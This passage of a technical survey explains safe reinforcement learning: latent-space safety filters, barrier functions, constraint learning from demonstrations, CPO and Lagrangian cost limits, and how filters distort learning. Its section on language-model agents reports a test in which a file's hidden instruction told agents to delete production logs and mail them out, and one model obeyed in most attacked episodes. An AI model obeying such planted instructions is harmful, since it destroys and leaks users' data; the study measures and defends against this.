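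The detector has to examine the transition because a false prediction can look like an ordinary state. In a test with a simulated car, a detector that checked only the latent state had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 77%, compared with 94% for one that used the networks' disagreement. In another simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a latent filter and 20% with the detector added. The detector also raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%.

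Wrong dynamics are harder to detect, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, let a simulated car enter a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions differed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius. They tested this on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were ten steps out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method.

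This method can respond only after a prediction has been wrong, so an abrupt change close to a failure may leave too little time to react. It also cannot detect wrong labels. Its guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not ensure that failures are prevented. With the settings for the tomato test, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most about 45% of the steps in a long run.

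The three errors can compound. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar stiff bag to the latent state of a soft one, the world model predicts the wrong motion, and even a perfect classifier then evaluates a future that will not happen. Choosing the action with the highest V makes this worse, as it does when learning from a fixed dataset.

### One filter for several robots

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, tested whether a single learned filter can protect robots with different bodies. The simulator supplied the distance between the robot and the obstacle, so they did not have to infer the constraint. The state, however, was learned, using a pretrained network that converts camera images, depth images and joint positions into a list of numbers for each robot link. CrossSafe adds features such as the link's velocity and accounts for its distance and direction from nearby surfaces.

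The tests used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks: putting bread in a basket, placing a container on a plate, serving a burger and fries, stacking blocks and stacking bowls. A drinks carton stood in the way, and the robots' ordinary planner did not account for it. Tabbara and colleagues trained each filter on four of the robots, leaving out a different one each time, and tested it on all five.

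| Method | Collisions, training robots | Collisions, new robot | Task success, training robots | Task success, new robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 64.1% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| Filter using another pretrained network, X-VLA | 50.4% | 53.8% | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| CrossSafe without the added features and geometry | 38.3% | 51.5% | 31.3% | 35.0% |
| CrossSafe | 39.8% | 49.8% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

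On average, the additions made little difference to collisions and reduced task success. They helped most with the Franka Panda, which has seven joints per arm, while the four training robots have six. On the Panda, the full CrossSafe method reduced collisions from 66.0% to 60.4%, whereas the version without the additions raised them to 76.0%. On the Piper, another new robot, the full method raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%.

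A filter that allows a collision in 40–50% of runs is far from safe, and the discount factor of 0.9 may be part of the reason. In the previous section's example, this value hid failures seven or more steps away. At CrossSafe's 25 decisions per second, seven steps take only 0.28 seconds.

### A barrier function for planning in latent space

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, plan a robot arm's motion in a latent space. Their network compresses the arm's seven joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, without using images. Each point in this space corresponds to a posture of the arm, and the planner moves in small steps towards a target. In an earlier version, a collision classifier steered the search, which often got stuck because the classifier's output was nearly flat far from an obstacle and very steep close to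 it.

Ravula and Ramesh replace the classifier with a learned barrier function h. They train h to be at least 1 in collision-free postures and at most −1 in collisions, with a penalty for violating the discrete barrier condition. If a step violates the condition, the planner corrects it by moving in the direction that increases h fastest. A plan succeeds if the hand ends within 10 mm of the target and an exact geometric check finds no collision.

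| Obstacle | Success with the barrier function | Success with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed obstacle | 75.6% | 63.6% |
| Four possible positions | 83.8% | not tested |
| Random position and size | 33.0% | 70.5% |

The 63.6% comes from the best of 35 classifier settings, so the barrier function has a clear advantage with a fixed obstacle, although 18% of its plans still collided. With random obstacles, it did much worse than the original classifier-based planner. Ravula and Ramesh blame this partly on the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. During the tests, h was often negative, and the barrier condition then requires only a gradual recovery. At the best setting for random obstacles, a state with h = −1 had to rise only to −0.95 at the next step.

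### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

If nobody can label failures, a robot can try to infer the constraint from what experts avoid. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's, while the robot learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. The method needs recordings of the expert's states but not of the expert's actions.

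Their discriminator gives a move from s to s′ the score

h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

which is nonnegative exactly when the move satisfies the discrete barrier condition. Training raises the score for the expert's moves and lowers it for the robot's. It also pushes h above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the robot's.

This labeling assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the robot does is unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the robot improves. In a state that the expert and the robot visit equally often, the two labels cancel out and no longer determine the sign of h.

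In simulation, adding the barrier function to two imitation methods reduced collisions with a new wall from 20.5% and 12.3% of runs to zero. A third method had no collisions with or without it. Vishwakarma and colleagues then tested a small real car in 20 runs per method. With a planner, the barrier function reduced collisions from six to zero, and the car reached its goal in 13 runs instead of none. With a neural network policy, collisions fell from ten to zero, but the car reached its goal only once. With no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

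Demonstrations are ambiguous because a region that experts never enter may be dangerous or just not useful to them. Suppose every demonstration goes to the left of a table. The recordings would be the same whether the right side had a staircase or was only a longer route. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore suppress safe behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations. For example, drivers who always brake gently, at 2.5 m/s², start braking 80 m from the wall when travelling at 20 m/s. A robot that learns from them may treat being 50 m away at that speed as unsafe, although it needs only 40 m to stop.

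Inverse constraint learning resolves part of this ambiguity by assuming that the expert maximizes a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint. As Nakamura and colleagues explain, any higher-reward path that the expert did not take must break the constraint. If the expert wants to arrive quickly and walks 12 m around the left of the table when the right-hand route is 8 m, something on the right must be forbidden. The choice doesn't show which part of that route is forbidden, and if the expert overlooked the shortcut, the method would infer a false constraint. If the right-hand route were 15 m, the choice wouldn't show whether it was forbidden. Demonstrations of other tasks can help, because a region that is useless for one task may lie on the best path for another.

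Demonstrations can also make dangerous states look safe. The recordings for the real car contained only positions, which do not show whether a car is going too fast to stop.

### Filters for language-model agents

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses the model's internal activations as the state, a harmful response as the failure and a trained classifier as the margin function. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also uses activations as the state, but it turns learned safety classifiers into barrier functions, and its action is a correction to the activations during text generation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) works with the text itself and uses reinforcement learning to train a filter that detects unavoidable violations and steers the agent back towards safety.

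*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids continuous states. Its filter is for agents that act through tool calls, such as commands to read or delete a file. The state is a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation. The action is a type of tool call, and the failure is an irreversible harmful call. The agent can always stop and hand over to a human.

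When a system has finitely many states, a computer can bound the probability of failure within a set number of calls by working backwards through every state. Baheri and Wei estimate the outcome probabilities from logs, then assume the worst values the data cannot rule out. If an action never appears in the logs and could lead to harm, their filter blocks it. A comparison method treated the estimates as exact, so it gave unseen hazards a probability of zero, and an adversarial agent could cause harm every time.

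The filter was tested in a simulated file system with one scripted agent and six agents built on small language models. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The largest model, in its deterministic setting, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes without the filter. The filter blocked the deletion in all 39, and the model's task success stayed at 55.3%.

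The guarantee covers any agent that uses the filter, including stronger ones, but only if the listed facts include everything that affects the outcome of a call. If earlier events can also change the outcome probabilities by a total of up to η, the bound on the failure probability rises by up to Tη/2 over T calls. Baheri and Wei measured a difference of 0.08, which could be due to chance. If it were real, it could add 0.4 to the bound for a ten-call task, eight times the permitted risk of 0.05. The engineer must also define the failures by hand, and a more capable agent may find a harmful use of a tool that the definition does not cover.

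## Constrained policy optimization and limits on expected cost

In constrained policy optimization (CPO), the designer assigns a cost to undesirable states, and the agent learns to maximize its return while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. The agent can estimate this total from its own runs, so CPO needs neither a safe set nor a model of the dynamics. It works on robots with a hundred state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle. However, because the limit applies to an average, some individual runs can still go badly.

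### A limit instead of a safe set

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function C and a limit d to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The expected cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where Cₜ is the cost at step t. If J(π) is the expected return, the agent has to maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

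For the braking car, the cost could be 1 when it hits the wall and 0 otherwise. Apart from discounting, J_C is then the probability of a crash. The agent can estimate it by averaging the costs of many runs, without computing a stopping distance. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of runs and how much their costs vary. For a cost whose standard deviation between runs is 20, the average of 50 runs has a standard error of about 2.8, whether the robot has two state variables or a hundred.

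A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward in each undesirable state. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons not to. No formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty, so the designer has to train an agent to find out whether a given penalty works. A fixed penalty that makes the final policy safe also does not ensure that policies earlier in training are safe.

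Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what the agent should do. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also expect a separate cost function to transfer more easily between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

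Linear programming can solve a constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and a known model. For continuous states and neural network policies, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which aims to keep the expected cost of every policy during training, not just the final one, within or close to the limit.

### Predicting the cost of a new policy

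CPO changes the policy in small updates. Before each update, it has to predict the new policy's cost from runs of the old one, because running the new policy to measure its cost could be unsafe.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the change in expected future cost if the agent takes action a once in state s, then goes back to following the old policy π. For a new policy π′,

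J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (average of A_C) / (1 − γ),

where the average covers the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. This equation is exact, but the agent doesn't yet know which states π′ will visit. CPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited, which gives an approximation called a surrogate. Suppose γ = 0.99, the current cost is 8 and the limit is 10. If the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.02, the surrogate predicts an increase of 0.02/0.01 = 2, which brings the cost exactly to the limit.

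The surrogate can be badly wrong if the policy changes a lot. Suppose the braking car makes one decision per second and starts 65 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The old policy always brakes fully and stops 25 m short of the wall. In every state it visits, the car could coast for one second, then brake fully and still stop in time, so coasting has a cost advantage of zero. The surrogate therefore predicts zero crashes for a policy that always coasts.

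For small changes, the error shrinks faster than the change. If the new policy has a 5% chance of coasting at each decision, it crashes in about 1% of runs. Halving that chance to 2.5% reduces crashes to 0.25% of runs.

Achiam and colleagues derive a bound on this error in two steps. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, ignoring its sign, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' distributions of visited states. That difference is at most 2γD/(1 − γ), where D measures how differently the two policies choose actions in the states the old policy visits. (D is the average total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.) The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears again because one different choice can affect every later state. Together, the two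 steps give

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + (average of A_C)/(1 − γ) + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²,

where the average now covers the old policy's states. The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's return.

### From the bound to an algorithm

In theory, an update could keep the whole right-hand side below d while maximizing the lower bound on the return. If the first policy met the limit and all the averages were exact, the cost would never exceed the limit and the return would never fall. But when γ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the updates would be tiny. CPO drops this term and limits the change in the policy directly:

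maximize the average of A(s, a)
subject to J_C(π) + (average of A_C)/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL divergence from π ≤ δ.

Here A is the advantage for the reward. The KL divergence is another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies that satisfy the last condition form the trust region. Suppose a policy draws the car's braking from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With δ = 0.01, one update can shift the mean in every state by at most about 0.14 m/s².

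Solving this problem exactly for thousands of network weights would take too long. CPO therefore treats the return and the cost as linear in the change x to the weights, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximize g · x subject to c + b · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost, and c = J_C(π) − d is the current excess over the limit. The matrix H describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's actions. The solution has the form

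x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ.

The number ν converts cost into units of return, and it is zero if the limit doesn't restrict this update. λ scales the step to fit the trust region. With a single limit, both can be computed with a formula. The largest policy network in the experiments had about 9,000 weights, so H had about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of H and vectors.

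For example, suppose a policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so x can have a length of at most 0.1. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 50), and let the cost be 2 below its limit. Without the cost limit, the best step would be (0.06, 0.08), which raises the return by 0.5 and the cost by 4. CPO instead takes the step (0.092, 0.04), which raises the return by 0.43 and the cost by exactly 2.

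No step in this trust region can lower the cost by more than 5, so the problem has no solution if an earlier error has left the policy's cost more than 5 above its limit. In that case, CPO ignores the return and takes a recovery step, which is the step in the trust region that lowers the cost most. Here that step is (0, −0.1).

The real functions are not exactly linear or quadratic, so a proposed step can violate the constraints. CPO therefore ends each update with a backtracking line search, which shortens the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits. This check uses data from the old policy, so the new policy is first tested in the next batch of runs, which contained 50,000 or 100,000 time steps in the experiments.

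### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the trust region problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The guarantee therefore allows every policy, including one that is unsafe at every step. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600 and the maximum discounted total to 200. The cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

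A smaller trust region would make the guarantee meaningful but the learning extremely slow. To reduce the permitted excess to 1 with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which would make each step about 1,400 times shorter. The proof also assumes exact averages, while the algorithm estimates them from samples.

The bound explains why CPO uses a surrogate and a trust region, and why small updates should cause small errors. It cannot certify a training run, so evidence that CPO limits the cost must come from experiments.

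### Circles, apples and bombs

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earned reward for running fast around a large circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip was 6 wide. In Gather, the agent earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb.

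The agents were a point mass with 9 state dimensions, the ant with 32 and a simple humanoid with 102. The humanoid attempted only Circle, so there were five combinations of agent and task. The comparison methods were TRPO, a trust region method that ignores the cost, and primal-dual optimization, which adjusts a penalty ν after every update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d)).

The penalty rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it. CPO instead calculates ν from scratch for every update.

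CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the point mass. TRPO broke the limits, which confirms that the constraints conflicted with the reward. Primal-dual optimization usually met the limit by the end but not throughout training. On Circle, for example, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. The cost then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its return.

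Fixed penalties were even harder to choose. On the ant's Circle task, an agent trained with a penalty of 1 maximized its reward but incurred a very high cost, while one trained with a penalty of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

Most of the published cost curves show a shaped cost rather than the actual cost. For every combination of agent and task except the point mass on Gather, CPO limited this shaped cost, which adds a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The shaped cost can rise before the agent does anything unsafe, and it provides a safety margin because it can't be lower than the actual cost. In a separate test that measured the actual cost, CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining error.

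The results also depended on tuning one setting in the estimate of the cost advantage. For the ant and the humanoid, this setting had to be below 1, because otherwise CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values, and the two below 1 worked almost equally well. Testing the value of 1 on a physical robot could have caused accidents.

### Safety Gym and the return of adaptive penalties

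OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a shared set of 18 simulated tasks with constraints for testing such methods. A point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Depending on the task, it must avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorize a safe path.

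Ray and colleagues used these tasks to compare CPO with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty as primal-dual optimization does. They added this penalty to TRPO and to PPO, a simpler learning method. The table shows averages at the end of training, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1 on each measure. The cost rate measures unsafe steps over all of training.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
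|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO was designed to keep expected cost within a limit, but it failed to do so and removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues called this poor performance surprising. The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess, but they also lost two thirds or more of the return, so part of their safety may come from attempting less.

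In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) wrote that Safety Gym had revealed the limits of CPO and led to a different approach, PID Lagrangian methods. These methods address the penalty's delayed response to the cost. Suppose the right penalty is 1, the current penalty is 0, α = 0.01 and the cost is 10 above its limit. The penalty rises by 0.1 per update, so it takes ten updates to reach 1, and the cost stays too high in the meantime. The penalty then keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit. By then the penalty is too high, which lowers the return. The cost therefore oscillates around the limit.

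The PID method, adapted from industrial controllers, adds one term that responds immediately to any current excess over the cost limit and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. In Achiam's experiments, the first term damped the oscillations, and the second could prevent the cost from overshooting.

Achiam also warned that Safety Gym's hazards are too crude to show whether a system is safe to use in the real world, though the benchmark can show whether a learning method is well designed.

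### Faster corrections in 2026

Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce these oscillations further. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the slowly changing penalty and adds a correction that acts only when the policy is over its limit. The size of the correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the network's weights. If the cost is 10 above the limit and changes by 5 per unit of distance in the weights, the policy is about 2 units from the limit. If the cost changes by 50 per unit, the distance is about 0.2, and a step of 2 would overshoot. CSPO sizes the correction to cover a chosen fraction of this distance. The correction vanishes once the policy meets its limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

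They compared CSPO with 11 older methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives late-training return and cost for the seven tasks that have published figures for all three methods shown.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
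| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |
| Car, goals | 27.11 / 24.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 26.67 / 27.4 |
| Point, buttons | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| Point, goals | 23.79 / 23.7 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 |

CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, while CPO exceeded it on four of the seven in the table. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian method is much smaller in these results than in those from 2019. On HalfCheetah, one of the nine tasks, at least four older methods earned higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit.

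CSPO still exceeded the cost limit during training. When its policies for the ant, humanoid and HalfCheetah did so, they took between about two and seven rounds of data collection, on average, to get back below it. Belouadah and colleagues' violation rates exclude the first 30% of training, when an untrained agent may be most dangerous.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, point to another cause of oscillation, which is that the penalty falls once the policy meets its limit, so the reward can pull the policy back over it. When their method predicts that an action is too costly, it tries a few dozen small random changes to the action, looks for one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards the best one. The strength of this guidance never decreases, so it applies in full if the policy becomes unsafe again. The method affects only training and does not correct the actions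 the robot carries out.

One of the two versions tested, based on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data, kept its average cost at or below 14.4 on all eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, well under the limit of 25. On HalfCheetah its cost was zero, compared with an average of 195 for an ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC. On the task of steering a point robot to goals, it earned a reward of 25.6 at a cost of 12.6, while CPO earned 7.1 at a cost of 19.4. CPO was still improving when training stopped, so this comparison shows that it learns more slowly but doesn't show that it would end up worse.

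### Starting from a safe policy

CPO, CSPO and SGPC can all start with an untrained policy, and they learn about costs by incurring them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) instead starts with a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, predicts how much more cost would follow if the agent took that action and then switched to the cautious policy. It raises this prediction where the learned model of the dynamics is uncertain. If the predicted cost plus the cost so far in the episode would reach the limit, the cautious policy acts instead.

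For example, suppose the limit is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, and discounting is negligible. The agent may take its own action if the predicted further cost is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 5. This works like a safe set in which the state includes the remaining cost allowance.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy used in every training episode meets the limit on expected cost. The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model and whose expected future cost, in every state, is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. It also assumes known bounds on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change from state to state. The practical version estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply if this estimate is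 wrong.

In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout. Its final performance was at least as good as that of every comparison method that also met the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the limit after every update.

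Simply continuing to train a cautious policy can work badly. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a task on which a policy trained from recorded data did worse after further training than a policy trained from scratch. The initial training had deliberately exaggerated the cost of unfamiliar actions, so the agent stayed close to the recorded behaviour and explored little. The recordings also provided no suitable starting value for the Lagrangian penalty. The paper's method uses the same recordings to correct the cost estimates before the agent starts acting, then adjusts the penalty with a PID controller.

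### What an average permits

A method can meet its cost limit in every update and still produce behaviour that few people would call safe. In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and each unsafe step usually costs 1. A policy with an average cost of 25 passes, although it is unsafe in about 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode.

The average also does not show how unsafe steps are distributed across episodes. One unsafe step in each of 100 episodes gives the same average cost as 100 unsafe steps in one episode and none in the other 99. The average cost of the SGPC policy for the point robot was 12.6, with a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had stayed within the limit of 25, the standard deviation could not have been more than 12.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit.

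Discounting gives late failures less weight. With γ = 0.995, an unsafe step at the end of a 1,000-step run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Under the discounted definition, a humanoid with a limit of 10 could be safe for the first 573 steps of every run and unsafe for the remaining 427, and still meet its limit.

An agent that maximizes return under a limit on expected cost will incur cost up to that limit if doing so raises its return. Suppose a robot can take a slow route with a return of 4 and no cost, or a fast route with a return of 10 and a cost of 1. If expected cost is limited to 0.1 per run, the best policy takes the fast route in 10% of runs and has an average return of 4.6. This is acceptable if the cost represents wear on a motor, but not if it represents hitting a person.

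### Stricter limits

One remedy is to limit a measure of risk instead of the average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. That average is 1 for the policy with one unsafe step in every episode and 20 for the policy with 100 unsafe steps in one of every 100 episodes, so a limit of 5 would rule out the second policy.

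The right measure depends on what an unsafe step does. If a motor can overheat briefly but not for long, one unsafe step in every episode is better than 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100. If the first contact does all the damage, as in a crash, the second pattern is far better because only one episode in 100 causes damage. A chance constraint on any violation would then be appropriate, while conditional value at risk would favour the policy that crashes in every episode.

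Another remedy is to set the limit at or near zero. If costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability. In tests with a limit of 5, both versions of SGPC kept their average cost at or below 3.0 on all four tasks, while one ordinary Lagrangian method averaged 390 on one of them.

Very low limits are hard to learn from, however. If a policy fails in one run out of 1,000, a batch of 50 runs contains no failures 95% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, so the constraint doesn't change the policy's behaviour. A shaped cost helps because it can penalise dangerous states before a failure occurs. A limit of zero also violates the theoretical assumptions behind some of these methods. The analysis of CSPO assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero and costs can't be negative.

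A third remedy is a state-wise constraint, which applies a separate limit in every state, so that safe behaviour in one state can't compensate for unsafe behaviour in another. The simplest version, which Ray and colleagues mention, limits the expected cost of the next action. This is not enough for a system with momentum, such as the braking car, because a crash can become unavoidable before any single action causes a collision.

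A useful state-wise limit must therefore account for future failures. Reachability-constrained learning does this by limiting a learned safety value in each state, and a barrier filter does it by restricting each action. Both need at least an approximation of the safe set, which a CMDP was meant to avoid computing. Ganai and colleagues note that practical systems often need both hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break only when a hard constraint takes priority.

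## How a safety filter affects what the agent learns

A safety filter changes the actions a policy proposes, so it also changes the experience the policy learns from. Suppose the braking car earns a reward for reaching the wall quickly and stopping there, and its untrained policy always proposes to coast. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, a switching filter takes over, brakes fully and stops the car just in time. The car receives its reward, and the learning algorithm attributes the reward to the proposal to coast.

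More training doesn't correct this, because at the edge of the safe set the filter replaces every proposal with full braking. Proposing to coast, accelerate or brake therefore has the same result, and the agent can't learn from the data to prefer braking. If the filter is later removed, the car hits the wall at 20 m/s.

Yun and colleagues tested this on their simulated quadrotor, which had to follow a loop without crossing a ceiling. The trained policy was safe in every test episode with its filter and in none without it. Adding the filter only after training also kept the quadrotor safe, but its tracking was 41–45% worse than with a policy trained through the filter.

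### Why the learning signal disappears

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. The paper studies filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposal, as a barrier filter does. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the car's barrier filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², so every weaker proposal becomes 2.5 m/s². Suppose braking at 4 m/s² would earn the highest return there, but the policy proposes to coast. Changing the proposal from 0 to 0.1 m/s² doesn't change the executed action, so the algorithm gets no sign that braking harder would help.

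The engineer can place the filter in the agent or in the environment. If the filter is in the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes. The critic, a network that estimates returns, then evaluates the proposed action. A perfect critic gives all braking proposals from 0 to 2.5 m/s² the same value, so the policy has no gradient to follow in that range.

When the filter is treated as the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action, so it can have a useful slope at 2.5 m/s². But the policy update multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposed action, and that rate is zero.

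When an action has several variables, the filter removes only part of the learning signal. If it limits a drone's thrust but not its turning, the policy can still learn how to turn. The filter removes more of the signal at a corner of the set of safe actions, where several limits apply at once.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same on both sides. Even the updates are identical for some algorithms, such as A2C, which samples its actions at random and has a critic that evaluates only states. Random sampling also reduces the aliasing problem, because the agent sometimes proposes braking harder than the filter requires, which gives the algorithm data on what happens when it does.

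Whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy matters for TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state. With the filter in the environment, an imperfect critic may still have some slope where a perfect one would be flat, but with the filter in the policy, the gradient there is exactly zero. Markgraf and colleagues compared both approaches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering a point around obstacles. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

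### Which action to record

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to record an intervention in the training data:

- the proposed action, with the reward that followed
- the proposed action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward
- the executed action, with the reward that followed
- two records, one with the proposed action and a penalty, the other with the executed action

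Recording the executed action correctly attributes the car's stop to full braking. However, on-policy algorithms such as PPO are designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy. Suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s². It would almost never brake at 5 m/s², and such a sample affects the update to the mean five times as strongly as a sample one standard deviation away. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 can learn from another controller's actions, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording executed actions only for these algorithms.

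One benchmark compared three kinds of safety filter on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose, replacement picks a safe action at random, and masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. All three filters prevented every constraint violation, while agents without a filter still violated constraints after training converged.

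Replacement earned the highest average reward and relied on its filter least. Projection did worse, probably in part because it tends to leave the system close to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. Masking avoids aliasing, but this version required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. That version would not suit the car, whose safe actions near the wall are all at one end of the range.

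Recording executed actions helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a random replacement is less like what the policy would have chosen. The penalty worked best with both methods, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Agents trained with it even earned more reward than the average agent without a filter.

### Penalizing interventions

A common penalty is w‖u − u_exec‖², where u is the proposed action, u_exec is the executed one and w is a weight. If w = 0.1 and the filter brakes at 5 m/s², the penalty is 2.5 for proposing to coast but only 0.4 for proposing to brake at 3 m/s², so training favors proposals to brake harder. Since the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns to predict later interventions, so the policy can learn to slow down before the filter acts.

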